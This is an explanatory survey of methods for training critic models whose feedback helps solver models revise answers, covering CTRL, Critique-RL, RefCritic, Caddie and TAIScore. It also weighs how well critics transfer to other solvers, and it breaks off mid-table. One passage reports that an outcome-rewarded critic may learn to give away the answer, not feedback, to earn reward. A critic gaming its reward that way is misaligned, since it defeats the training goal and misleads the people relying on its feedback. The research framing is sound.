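# Training critics against diverse pools of solver models

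## How a critic is trained by whether its feedback helps

In language model research, a critic is a model that reads a problem and a proposed answer and writes a critique, which is feedback on the answer. The model that writes the answer is the solver; papers also call it the actor, generator, policy or agent. After reading the critique, the solver writes a new answer, called a refinement. Researchers build such pairs because a model that fails at a problem can sometimes succeed at a second attempt if it is told what went wrong, and because people struggle to check long machine-written solutions.

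Suppose a solver is asked to solve 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5. It writes 3x − 2 = 2x + 5 and concludes that x = 7. The critic replies that the 3 applies to both terms in the bracket, and advises the solver to expand again and test the result in the original equation. The solver then writes 3x − 6 = 2x + 5, gets x = 11, and confirms that both sides equal 27. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the score has risen by 1. The refinement gain is the success rate of the refinements minus that of the first answers, measured over many problems. A verifier, which is a model that only scores or accepts answers, could have marked x = 7 as wrong, but the solver would have had to find the mistake alone.

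### CTRL: a critic for one fixed solver

Models do not reliably write useful critiques without special training. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, using Qwen2.5-Coder, an open coding model, on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. The model solved 7.88% of the problems at the first attempt and 8.36% after critiquing and revising its own code. When it could see the code's test results before writing the critique, it solved 11.76%. So the model could write and act on good advice when it had test results, and its main weakness was finding faults by reading the code.

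CTRL (Critic Training via Reinforcement Learning) tries to teach a critic to give feedback that helps a solver. It starts with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder. One is the solver, which stays fixed throughout, and the other is trained as the critic on 18,820 programming problems with tests. Each critique contains an analysis of the code, suggestions for improvement and a verdict of correct or incorrect. The critic's prompt includes an instruction not to provide a solution.

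In the first, supervised stage, the critic learns by imitating examples. To make them, the researchers run the solver's code in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and turn the outcome into a hint. If the code passes every test, the hint is to praise it briefly. If it fails them all, the hint is to suggest starting over. If it passes only some tests, the hint contains an input with the expected and actual outputs, and if it crashes, the hint contains the faulty lines and the error. The model is shown the hint and writes a critique, but is told not to mention the hint. The researchers discard critiques that mention it anyway, and train the critic to produce the rest from the problem and the code alone.

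This stage left the success rate after revision at 8.36%, the same as when the untrained model criticized its own solutions. The critic got better at telling working code from broken code, but its advice broke almost as many solutions as it fixed. Of all solutions, 3.52% went from wrong to right and 3.03% went from right to wrong.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. The solver writes four solutions to each problem to reduce overfitting to a narrow set of answers. For each solution, the critic writes eight critiques, the solver revises its code once per critique, and the sandbox runs every revision. A critique earns 1 if the revised code passes all the tests and 0 otherwise, regardless of its wording. After this stage, success reached 11.76%, the level that the untrained model had reached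 only when it could see test results, and the share of ruined solutions fell to 0.85%. Although the critic was trained only on single rounds, three rounds of critique and revision raised success to 15.15%.

### From test results to training signal

Write y for the first answer, y′ for the refinement and R for the score. CTRL adjusts the critic to maximise

E[R(y′)],

the expected score of the refinement, where E stands for the average over problems, first answers, critiques and refinements. Other methods reward the improvement:

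E[R(y′) − R(y)].

CTRL trains the critic on these rewards using GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models in mathematics. GRPO samples a group of outputs for the same input and calculates an advantage for each, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Every word in an output shares the same advantage. An older method, PPO, needs a second network to predict the reward. Xie and colleagues tried PPO first and found the predictions unstable, which they attributed to the difficulty of identifying which part of a critique led to the reward.

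Suppose that the critic in the algebra exercise writes four critiques of the answer x = 7, and the solver revises once after each:

| Critique | Refinement | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 3 applies to both terms in the bracket. Expand again. | x = 11 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Check your arithmetic. | x = 7 | 0 | −0.58 |
| You moved 2x across with the wrong sign. | x = 1.4 | 0 | −0.58 |
| The solution is correct. | x = 7 | 0 | −0.58 |

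The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the first critique gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The critic becomes slightly more likely to name the faulty step and slightly less likely to write "check your arithmetic".

All four critiques concern the same first answer and go to the same solver. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) points out that the comparison therefore holds the problem and the solver's skill constant. The choice between the two formulas also makes no difference within a GRPO group, because subtracting R(y) shifts every reward and the group mean by the same amount. The subtraction matters only when a method compares rewards across different first answers.

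If all four critiques get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the critic learns nothing from the group. This happens when the solver always repairs the mistake, or never does, whatever the critic writes. So which problems the critic can learn from depends on the solver.

A single revision is a noisy measure of a critique, since the solver may succeed by luck. A method can reduce this noise by letting the solver revise several times and rewarding the critic for the average result. Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* with Caddie, a critic that advises an agent partway through its work. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, here by searching for evidence. Five continuations per critique led to about the same final performance as one, so they used one, which takes less compute. They trained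 Caddie from task outcomes alone, without the supervised stage that CTRL uses, and it raised the success rate of its fixed solver, the small model Qwen3-4B, from 21.6% to 46.9% on questions that require several linked facts.

Many tasks have no tests or answer key. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge model to determine the reward instead. The solver writes five refinements for each critique, and the judge compares each one with the first answer. The critique's reward is the share of refinements that the judge rates as better, with ties counting as half.

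### What a refinement score fails to measure

Some of the gain after a critique would have come without it. Kim and colleagues had the model Qwen3-8B revise the same set of texts under different conditions. Its score on a writing benchmark rose by 0.97 points with no critique, 1.01 with a generic critique, 0.55 with a critique of a different text, and 2.78 with their trained critic's critique of the text being revised. A second pass alone therefore accounts for about a third of the largest gain. GRPO cancels the gain from a second pass on average, because all the critiques in a group benefit equally, but a reported refinement gain still includes it unless the experiment has a no-critique control.

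Polezhaev and colleagues tried using the control in training. Instead of the group mean, they subtracted the average result of continuations without a critique, so a critique earned a positive advantage only if it led to a better result than that average. In a small comparison, this variant improved early but later fell behind. They suggest this happened because, once most critiques beat the no-critique average, even the weaker ones in a group receive a positive advantage.

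A more serious weakness is that these rewards can leave the critic poor at judging whether an answer is correct. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained critics with each of the two formulas above, and both made the critic too cautious. It encouraged the solver to keep its answers, which protected the right ones but left many wrong ones in place. A third reward, which gave 1 for repairing a wrong answer and only 0.2 for preserving a right one, produced a critic that persuaded the solver to change correct answers. They therefore train the critic first to judge answers correctly, then add the refinement reward. On a mathematics benchmark, a 3-billion-parameter solver scored 36.9% alone, 46.1% with a critic trained by CTRL's method and 48.6% with one trained by theirs.

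Good judgement does not guarantee good advice either. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to imitate a stronger model's critiques of competition mathematics. This raised its accuracy in judging answers from 51.8% to 80.6%, but raised success after refinement only from 14.5% to 15.0%. Reinforcement learning then raised success after refinement to 21.2%. It rewarded the critic for correct judgement and, when the critic correctly identified a wrong answer, for the share of eight refinements that were right. The refinement reward explains only part of the gain, because success reached 19.6% when the researchers ran the same two phases of training with the judgement reward alone.

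A critic can also earn reward by giving away the answer. In the algebra exercise, a critique consisting only of "the answer is 11" would have earned full marks. Polezhaev and colleagues warn that on self-contained problems, a critic rewarded by outcomes may learn to solve the problem and let the solver copy its answer. Such a critic can help only on problems it can solve, so it has little to offer a stronger solver.

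### Error source and reviser

The solver has two roles in this training. It produces the initial answers, and the critic learns what to look for from the mistakes in them. It also revises those answers using the critic's advice. From whether the solver manages to carry out the advice, the critic learns how to phrase it, how much detail to give and how large a change to ask for.

Methods that train a critic to copy a teacher's critiques use the solver only as a source of errors. Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Solve*, trained small critics for coding agents this way. They ran two agents on programming tasks, had Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, comment on the work every few steps, and trained the critic to reproduce the comments. They kept comments from failed runs, reasoning that success depends more on the agent than on the critic. A second round of training taught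 the critic to prefer comments that a judge model rated correct and clear, regardless of whether the agent eventually succeeded. CTRL's first stage also uses the solver only for its mistakes. Its second stage, like any method that rewards critiques by the refinements they lead to, uses the solver both as a source of errors and to test whether critiques help.

The two approaches can fail in different ways when the critic is used with a new solver. A critic that has only imitated a teacher may have learned about mistakes that the new solver doesn't make. A critic rewarded by refinement may also have learned to give advice in a way that suits one particular reviser. For example, "Rewrite the loop with a union-find structure" helps only a solver that knows how to build one. Critics do seem to fit their solver to some degree. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, a critic trained with the same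 solver it later advised brought larger gains than critics trained with other solvers.

The obvious remedy is to train the critic with more than one solver. A solver pool is the set of solvers whose answers or refinements are used to train one critic. It may mix models of different sizes, from different developers, or from different points in one model's training. This is meant to reward the critic more for identifying mistakes common to many solvers, and for giving advice that many revisers can follow, than for feedback specific to one of them.

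To check this, researchers need a held-out solver, one that they use to test the critic but not to train it. Yu and colleagues trained their critic using four Llama models from Meta, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, each of which wrote both first answers and refinements. They used a fifth, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, only for testing. Because it is a larger version of one of the four, success with it is weaker evidence about solvers in general than success with an unrelated model would be.

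A good result on a held-out solver does not show that a pool was needed. Polezhaev and colleagues trained Caddie with a single solver and tested it on three others. To attribute a good result to the pool, researchers have to train one critic on a single solver and another on several, give both the same amount of training, and compare them on a solver that neither was trained with.

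## What a critic trained with one solver does for others

Training a critic with several solvers makes sense only if training it with one leaves room for improvement. The baseline is therefore a critic trained with a single solver and then used to advise another. Researchers have tested such critics in writing, programming, mathematics and question answering. The critics generally helped the new solver, though usually less than the one they had trained with. In several of the tests, it is hard to tell how much of the help came from the critic's training.

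### How much depends on the reviser

Before training any critics, Kim and colleagues used untrained models to separate the critic's contribution from the reviser's. They took 1,000 tasks from WritingBench, a benchmark of writing assignments with an automatic evaluator. In five comparisons, they kept the solver and its first text but replaced an 8-billion-parameter critic with one of 32 or 70 billion. In four more, they gave the same text and critique to a larger reviser. The table gives the range of score changes on a 10-point scale.

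| Change | Rated quality of the critique | How fully the reviser followed it | Improvement in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger critic, same reviser | +0.10 to +0.33 | −0.22 to +0.04 | +0.02 to +0.15 |
| Larger reviser, same critique | none | +1.00 to +1.76 | +0.31 to +0.56 |

The larger critics wrote better-rated critiques every time, but the revisers followed them no more closely on average. The texts improved by only 0.09 points more, though the gain rose slightly in all five comparisons. Given an identical critique, larger revisers improved the texts by 0.39 points more than smaller ones. Part of this advantage may have nothing to do with the critique, because a model with 70 billion parameters can probably improve the text of a model with 3 billion unaided, and this analysis had no condition without a critique. However, this would not explain why the larger revisers also followed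 the advice much more fully.

One of the paired cases shows how a higher-rated critique can do less good. Qwen3-8B had to revise a martial-arts story so that calligraphy shaped its characters and conflict. A critic of the same size suggested adding a rival and strengthening the mentor's role, and Qwen3-8B did most of this. Qwen3-32B proposed a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, motives, climax, ending and dialogue. The judge rated this critique higher (9.00 against 8.33), but Qwen3-8B adopted only scattered pieces of it and scored 3.50 for following the advice, compared with 8.75 for the smaller critic's. Kim and colleagues call this a reachability gap, meaning that the advice exceeds what the reviser can carry out. They chose this case and three others to fit the pattern, so the cases illustrate a mechanism but don't show how common it is.

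Xie and colleagues found a similar irregularity in programming when they paired untrained Qwen2.5-Coder models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with critics that could see test results. The largest critic raised the largest solver's success rate by half but lowered the smallest solver's by 11%, while the middle-sized critic raised the smallest solver's by 22%. This evidence is weak because each solver seems to have solved only about ten problems unaided, judging by percentages that move in steps of a ninth, a tenth or an eleventh. A difference of three problems could therefore explain the contrast between the two critics' effects on the smallest solver.

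### The matching experiment

A critic's reward should depend on the reviser if the usefulness of its critiques does. Kim and colleagues therefore designed TAIScore (Targeted Actionable Improvement Score), a reward for tasks that have no answer key. A judge model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, reads the task, the first text, the critique and the revision. It rates whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the solver followed the advice, whether the text improved in the respect that the critique addressed, and whether everything stayed faithful to the task. The judge writes these four ratings first so that they inform an overall score from 1 to 10, but no formula combines them. Only the overall score serves as the reward in GRPO.

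TAIScore should give little credit to a critique that the solver ignored while improving something else, whereas a reward based on the revised text alone would give it full credit. TAIScore depends on a judge model's opinion, so the researchers had a second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, score 800 revisions, four for each of 200 tasks. The two judges' top choices overlapped on 89.5% of the tasks.

Three critics were trained with TAIScore to test whether a critic becomes specialised to the solver it trains with. All three started from the same copy of Qwen3-8B and had the same training budget. One trained with Llama-3.2-3B as its solver, one with Qwen3-4B and one with Qwen3-8B. Each solver wrote both the first texts and the revisions, so changing the solver changed both the source of the errors and the reviser.

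Each critic then critiqued Qwen3-8B's first texts on a new set of tasks. A judge that could not see the critiques picked the revisions it preferred to the first texts. The researchers paired each of these revisions with its first text and used the pairs to train Qwen3-8B by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a model more likely to write the preferred text of each pair and less likely to write the other. Finally, the retrained Qwen3-8B answered the WritingBench tasks.

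| Solver used to train the critic | Gain | Score of Qwen3-8B after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (matched critic) | +3.63 | 75.96 |
| Qwen3-4B | +2.75 | 75.08 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +2.29 | 74.62 |
| No critic and no DPO | none | 72.33 |

The matched critic produced the largest gain. The critic trained with Qwen3-4B produced 76% of that gain, and the one trained with Llama-3.2-3B produced 63%. Most of the benefit appears to carry over to a solver the critic never trained with.

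However, these gains measure how much better the solver wrote after a round of preference training, not how much it improved a draft by refining it. The judge also removed every revision it did not prefer to the original, so most advice that Qwen3-8B failed to carry out dropped out of the data. The experiment may therefore understate how much a mismatch between critic and solver hurts someone who uses the critic's advice directly.

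It is also unclear how much of the mismatched critics' gains of 2.29 and 2.75 points came from their training. Qwen3-8B could already write critiques, and the baselines do not include an untrained Qwen3-8B critic. In the same pipeline, an untrained gpt-oss-120B critic produced a gain of 3.08 points, and a Qwen3-8B critic rewarded for the rated quality of its critiques, regardless of what any solver did with them, produced 2.85. Both gains are higher than those of the mismatched critics, although 2.85 and 2.75 are too close to separate. Training with a different reviser therefore showed no advantage here over training with no reviser. The clearest result is the matched critic's advantage, but it rests on one target solver, one benchmark and apparently one training run per critic. The reported variation between repeated evaluations, about 0.1 points, comes from sampling new answers from the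 same trained solver, so it does not include variation between training runs.

### What to subtract before calling a gain transfer

In the control experiment described earlier, Kim and colleagues changed only the feedback that Qwen3-8B received. They ran it before any preference training, so it measures refinement gains directly. Qwen3-8B gained 2.78 points with the right critique and 0.97 points from a second attempt with no critique.

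The most informative control is the critique of a different text, which brought a gain of only 0.55. The researchers shuffled the trained critic's own critiques, so the control kept their style, length and tone and lacked only relevance. It did worse than no critique at all, so the gain of 2.78 cannot come merely from confident, well-organised feedback.

Controls like these matter even more when the solver is new, because a second attempt is worth a different amount to each solver. Suppose that a critic raises its own solver's success by 10 points and a stronger solver's by 6. It might look as if 60% of the benefit carried over. But if the stronger solver gains 5 points from a second attempt with no critique, and the original solver gains 1, the critic's advice was worth 9 points to one and 1 to the other. Two subtractions help to avoid the mistake:

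value of the advice = score after the critique − score after a second attempt without one

value of the training = score with the trained critic − score with the same critic before training

The gain from a second attempt without advice and the gain from an untrained critic both need measuring on the new solver. On WritingBench, Qwen3-8B's own second attempt accounts for 0.97 points of its improvement, which leaves 1.81 for the trained critic's advice. The untrained gpt-oss-120B critic raised the score by 1.49, so its advice was worth 0.52. The trained critic's advantage is much larger here than the results after DPO suggest. But Qwen3-8B was the matched solver, and the researchers did not repeat these controls with the two mismatched critics.

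### CTRL with a stronger solver

CTRL reports the results needed for one of the two subtractions. Its critic was trained with only Qwen2.5-Coder as the solver, then paired, without further training, with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that solved far more of the CodeContests problems unaided. GPT-4o both wrote the first programs and revised them, so it was a held-out solver in both roles. Xie and colleagues also ran the untrained Qwen2.5-Coder as a critic for both solvers. The table shows the percentage of problems solved without a critic and after one round of critique and revision with each critic.

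| Solver | Benchmark | No critic | Untrained critic | CTRL critic | Value of the training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | CodeContests | 7.88 | 8.36 | 11.76 | +3.40 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | LiveCodeBench | 30.54 | 32.14 | 33.21 | +1.07 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | MBPP+ | 77.83 | 77.83 | 78.84 | +1.01 |
| GPT-4o | CodeContests | 20.61 | 20.24 | 23.03 | +2.79 |
| GPT-4o | LiveCodeBench | 32.32 | 35.36 | 33.39 | −1.97 |
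| GPT-4o | MBPP+ | 77.67 | 76.67 | 77.83 | +1.16 |

On CodeContests, most of the benefit of training the critic carried over to GPT-4o. The untrained critic broke slightly more of GPT-4o's programs than it fixed, while the trained critic fixed 4.97% and broke 2.55%. After five rounds, GPT-4o solved 25.45% of the problems with the trained critic and 19.52% with the untrained one.

On LiveCodeBench, a set of newer programming problems, the training made the critic less useful to GPT-4o. GPT-4o repaired 3.93% of its programs with the untrained critic and only 2.14% with the trained one. With Qwen2.5-Coder as the solver, training raised repairs on the same benchmark from 2.50% to 3.39%. The critic may have adapted to Qwen2.5-Coder's mistakes or to its way of taking advice, but the differences are small enough that they could also be due to chance. They do come from averages over five runs, though,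 and with GPT-4o the trained critic was still behind after five rounds.

Averaged over the three benchmarks, training the critic added 1.82 points to Qwen2.5-Coder's score and 0.66 to GPT-4o's after one round, and 4.47 and 2.12 after five. So between a third and a half of the gain carried over to GPT-4o. The share is much higher on CodeContests alone.

Xie and colleagues also had the critic choose the better of two GPT-4o answers in a test that covers general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. It chose correctly 64.3% of the time, about as often as some stronger models, although it was trained only on code. The test involves no revision, so it shows only that the critic could assess errors from a new solver.

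### Critique-RL and Caddie with unfamiliar solvers

Xi and colleagues paired a critic built from Qwen2.5-7B with two stronger solvers, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The second is the same size as the critic and was trained on the outputs of the larger DeepSeek-R1 to reason at length. They do not state which solver they trained the critic with for these runs. But they call the DeepSeek pairing an evaluation setting and cite both pairings as evidence that a trained critic can move to other solvers, so they probably used the new solvers only for testing. Their gain of 3.72 points on school mathematics with Llama3.2-3B is probably not evidence about transfer, because their standard set-up builds the solver and the critic from the same base model.

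The table gives the percentage of correct answers for these pairings and the matched one. The supervised critic is the critic before reinforcement learning. MATH-500 is a 500-problem subset of the MATH benchmark. The critic was not trained on TheoremQA, whose problems require applying theorems from several sciences.

| Solver | Benchmark | No critic | Supervised critic | Critique-RL critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
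| Qwen2.5-7B (matched) | MATH | 45.74 | 51.84 | 58.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | 84.60 | 85.60 | 86.60 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 79.14 | 79.20 | 80.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (matched) | TheoremQA | 19.4 | 20.5 | 21.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | TheoremQA | 21.63 | 29.75 | 30.38 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | TheoremQA | 21.38 | 21.63 | 23.50 |

On the MATH problems, the gain shrank from 12.66 points with the matched solver to 2.00 and 1.20 with the others, in large part because the stronger solvers made fewer mistakes to repair. A fairer comparison divides each net gain by the solver's share of wrong first answers, which gives 23% for the matched solver, 13% for the DeepSeek model and 6% for the 72-billion-parameter model. The critic still helped the new solvers less by this measure, although strong solvers' mistakes are presumably also harder to spot and repair.

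On TheoremQA, the DeepSeek model gained 8.75 points and the matched solver gained 2.0, which seems to show the reverse, but reinforcement learning added only 0.62 points of the DeepSeek model's gain. The other 8.13 came with the supervised critic, which could hardly distinguish that model's right answers from its wrong ones. Its verdicts were correct 24.38% of the time, and approving every answer would have scored 21.63%. The critic is therefore unlikely to have caused most of the gain. The second attempt itself is a more likely cause, and a run without a critique would have shown whether it was.

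The ability to judge answers transferred to other solvers better than the ability to improve them. On MATH-500, the Critique-RL critic correctly judged 93.0% of the DeepSeek model's answers and 89.2% of the 72-billion-parameter model's. Approving every answer would have been correct for 84.6% and 79.1%, respectively.

The most recent evidence comes from Caddie, the critic for search agents. Polezhaev and colleagues tested it, without adaptation, on three held-out solvers. The solvers' success rates rose by 9.31 to 13.19 points when the question came with a set of passages, and by 0.81 to 6.19 points when the solver had to search Wikipedia. In all six cases Caddie did better on average than an untrained Qwen3-4B critic and an untrained Kimi K3, so its training had some value for every new solver. But the largest of these gains is about half of the 25.3 points that Qwen3-4B gained with Caddie.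 The smallest gain was for Qwen3.8-27B, which went from 26.69% to 27.50%. A ceiling effect can't explain this, since the model still failed on almost three-quarters of the questions.

All these tests pair a critic with a larger or more capable solver than the one it trained with. The reachability gap suggests that pairing it with a weaker solver could work less well, because a critic trained with a strong reviser may have learned to ask for changes that a weak one can't make. None of the four groups tested this with a trained critic.

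### Matched critics and general critics

When the solver is known in advance, a matched critic trains on the mistakes it will have to correct and learns what that solver can do with advice. Kim and colleagues argue for training critics this way, and their matched critic with 8 billion parameters led to better results than gpt-oss-120B, a model fifteen times as large. A developer who wants to improve one particular solver therefore has little reason to train the critic with others. The critic can become less well matched as the solver improves, so Kim and colleagues also tried updating it between rounds of solver training.

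A general critic makes sense when nobody knows which solver it will advise. A company might offer one critic to customers who use different models, or keep the same critic while replacing the solver every few months. Training a matched critic for each solver means repeating the reinforcement learning each time, with thousands of revisions from the new solver. Access to the solver is a smaller obstacle, because the method of Xie and colleagues needs only the solver's outputs, not its internal parameters.

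The option of using a critic with other solvers is also one reason to train a separate critic. Xi and colleagues compared theirs with SCoRe, which trains the solver to correct itself. Qwen2.5-7B reached 56.52% on MATH with SCoRe and 58.40% with their critic. They point out that the critic can be attached to another solver, whereas self-correction stays in the model that learned it. Like Xie and colleagues, they also hope that weaker critics can help people supervise models stronger than any available today, for which no matched critic can be trained yet.

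A critic trained with several solvers can help one of them less than a critic trained with that solver alone, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that advice to make a small local fix succeeds 60% of the time with a weak solver and 65% with a strong one, while advice to rewrite the solution by another method succeeds 20% and 80% of the time. A critic trained with the strong solver learns to recommend rewrites, which succeed only 20% of the time with the weak solver. A critic trained with both in equal numbers learns to recommend local fixes, because they succeed more often on average (62.5% against 50%). This raises the weak solver's success rate from 20% to 60% but lowers the strong solver's from 80% to 65%. The critic could avoid this loss if it could tell from an answer how capable the solver is and adjust its advice.

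To be worth training for a solver outside the pool, a pooled critic has to help that solver more than the best critic trained with any single member of the pool. The matched critic, trained with the solver itself, shows how much more improvement is possible. In the WritingBench experiment, a critic trained with Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B together, on the same total budget, would have had to raise Qwen3-8B's score by more than 2.75 points to justify the pool. A gain of 3.63 points would have made it as good as the matched critic. Kim and colleagues did not train a pooled critic, so their experiment doesn't show how much of that 0.88-point difference a pool could recover.

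## How solvers differ by size, family and training stage

A second solver can expose a critic in training to new mistakes, a different way of using advice, or both. Researchers have measured how solvers differ in their mistakes far more often than how they differ in using advice. Most of the evidence comes from untrained verifiers, so it is relevant to whether a critic would notice a mistake, but much less to whether the critic could explain it.

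### Size and the visibility of mistakes

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers to about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. To compare solvers fairly, the researchers used only problems that every solver had got wrong at least once when measuring how often a verifier rejected wrong answers.

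Weak solvers' mistakes were much easier to catch than strong solvers'. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The pattern held in all three subjects and for nearly all verifiers. Case studies suggest this is because weak solvers often contradict themselves, whereas a strong solver may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from the oversight. A judge model also found fewer surface errors, such as self-contradictions, from more capable solvers. Problem difficulty does not appear to explain the result. Although strong solvers fail mostly on hard problems, the verifiers' rejection rate showed no consistent trend with difficulty.

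Zhou and colleagues ranked solvers by success rate, which can be predicted only roughly from size. A pool with a 7-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model may contain less variety than expected from their sizes if the smaller model is newer and about as capable.

A weak solver supplies many mistakes that an untrained critic can already find, while the critic tends to miss a strong solver's mistakes. A larger untrained critic doesn't solve the problem. When the solver was strong, filtering its math answers with GPT-4o helped little more than filtering them with the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B, and the gain peaked at about 10 points.

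Some mistakes depend more on the problem than on the solver. For the benchmark *ProcessBench* (2024), Zheng, Zhang and colleagues had experts find the first faulty step, if any, in 3,400 mathematics solutions from 12 models. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% of those to school problems and 51.8% of those to the hardest olympiad problems contained a faulty step. No solver had a notably higher rate than the others. Harder problems may therefore teach a critic more about bad reasoning behind right answers than additional solvers would.

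### Who can use advice

In the WritingBench comparison of untrained models described earlier, larger revisers improved texts more than smaller ones did when given the same critique, though part of that advantage may not have come from the critique. *A²utoLPBench* (Ren, Han and colleagues, 2026) proposes a capability threshold below which a solver gains nothing from a critic or even does worse, but its evidence for the threshold is weak.

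Each solver gets word problems in linear programming, which means finding the best value of a quantity under linear constraints. It writes a program to compute the answer. An untrained critic, MiMo-V2.5, reads the problem, the program and its output, then agrees or objects with a short reason. The solver can revise twice. The table shows how many of 53 problems from the harder part of the MAMO benchmark each solver got right.

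| Solver | Alone | With the critic | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 17 | +6 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 14 | 16 | +2 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 8 | 16 | +8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 11 | 15 | +4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 7 | −1 |

The evidence for the threshold comes mainly from GPT-5.4. The critic objected to its work on 14 problems, and GPT-5.4 ended up with the right answer on only 2. On the other 12, it repeated its answer or wrote a program that crashed. Ren and colleagues had switched off its extended reasoning, but they did the same for Claude, Kimi and Qwen, which all gained.

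If there is a threshold, first-attempt scores don't reveal it. Kimi-K2.5 also solved 8 problems alone, and it doubled its score with a critic. MiMo-V2.5 solved only 7 alone but reached 15 with DeepSeek-V4 as its critic. GPT-5.4's net loss is a single problem, and the critic's advice did not cause its failure on one problem that it had solved alone. The set-up with a critic also adds a short tutorial on linear programming to the solver's instructions. Given the tutorial, GPT-5.4 wrote a program for that problem that printed nothing, and the critic approved it. The tutorial may also have contributed to the other solvers' gains, since the researchers never tested it without the critic.

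Strong solvers may also have trouble repairing the few mistakes they make. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model that answered 94% of problems correctly repaired 16.7% of its own mistakes without help, compared with 26.8% for GPT-3.5 and 29.1% for a Claude model. The paper suggests that stronger models' remaining errors are deeper, although a model with 94% accuracy makes few errors, so its repair rate rests on a small sample. Hints about where the error was lowered GPT-3.5's rate to 15.5% and Claude's to 12.8%. The models generated these hints themselves, and the hints may often have been wrong, so the result does not show that accurate hints would do harm.

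### Families and shared mistakes

A model family is a group of related models from one developer, such as Llama or Qwen. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) has the broadest comparison of families. Its main results cover 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, all post-trained, meaning trained further after learning to predict text. Each model solved problems from nine benchmarks and judged its own solutions, those of other models in its family and those of models from other families.

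The researchers measured how much each verifier could help a solver that keeps generating answers until the verifier accepts one:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

Suppose a solver is right half the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, the verifier accepts 45 right and 15 wrong, so 75% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 25 points over the solver's own accuracy. If it accepted 60% of the wrong answers, the gain would fall to 10 points.

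Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from checks by models in the same family, and most from checks by other families. The best solvers were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and their relatives, but slightly less likely to accept those from other families. Lu and colleagues presented every solution as a student's answer, so even a model's own work looked like outside text. The results are therefore probably not explained by the blind spot described in *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), in which models overlook errors in their own text that they catch in text from outside.

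One study suggests that verifiers favour reasoning that resembles their own. It measured how similar the verifier's and solver's solutions were in wording and content. The verifier accepted more wrong answers when the solutions were more similar, even when the two models came from different families. The solver's strength may account for part of this correlation. For a strong Qwen3 verifier, the other families include many weaker solvers, whose mistakes are easier to catch and whose scores have more room to rise. Comparing equally capable verifiers from different families on the same solver would separate the two explanations.

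The linear programming results show how easily a difference in critic quality can be mistaken for an effect of family. Both solvers did better with DeepSeek-V4 as critic than with MiMo-V2.5. MiMo-V2.5 solved 15 problems instead of 13, and DeepSeek-V4 solved 18 instead of 16. This may be because DeepSeek-V4 was the better critic, though Ren and colleagues argue that a critic from another model can catch errors that the solver's own model overlooks.

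If verifiers do favour reasoning like their own, a critic built from a Qwen model would most need practice on the mistakes of Qwen solvers. Solvers from other families would add different mistakes, which the critic is more likely to notice already. Choosing solvers only because they differ from the critic could therefore leave out the mistakes the critic handles worst.

Different companies' models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, where random choice would give 33%. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so agreement above chance need not come from shared training.

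In the larger set, sharing a developer was associated with about 7 more points of agreement, and sharing a base architecture with about 8. More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even after the researchers controlled for developer and architecture. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models when they compared only models from different developers.

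This limits what several strong solvers can add to a pool. Their mistakes are the hardest for a critic to find, but a second strong solver from another company may repeat many of the first solver's mistakes. Two weak solvers may differ more from each other but make mistakes that the critic needs less help with. However, both studies used multiple-choice questions, and models that choose the same wrong option may have reached it by different reasoning.

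### Training stage

A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers then usually train it on examples of instructions and good responses, and often use reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. Versions from different stages could add variety to a solver pool even if they all come from the same base model.

Goel and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned models of similar size and accuracy. The score they used is 0 when two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and its maximum is 1.

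| Pair | Base versions | Instruction-tuned versions |
|---|---|---|
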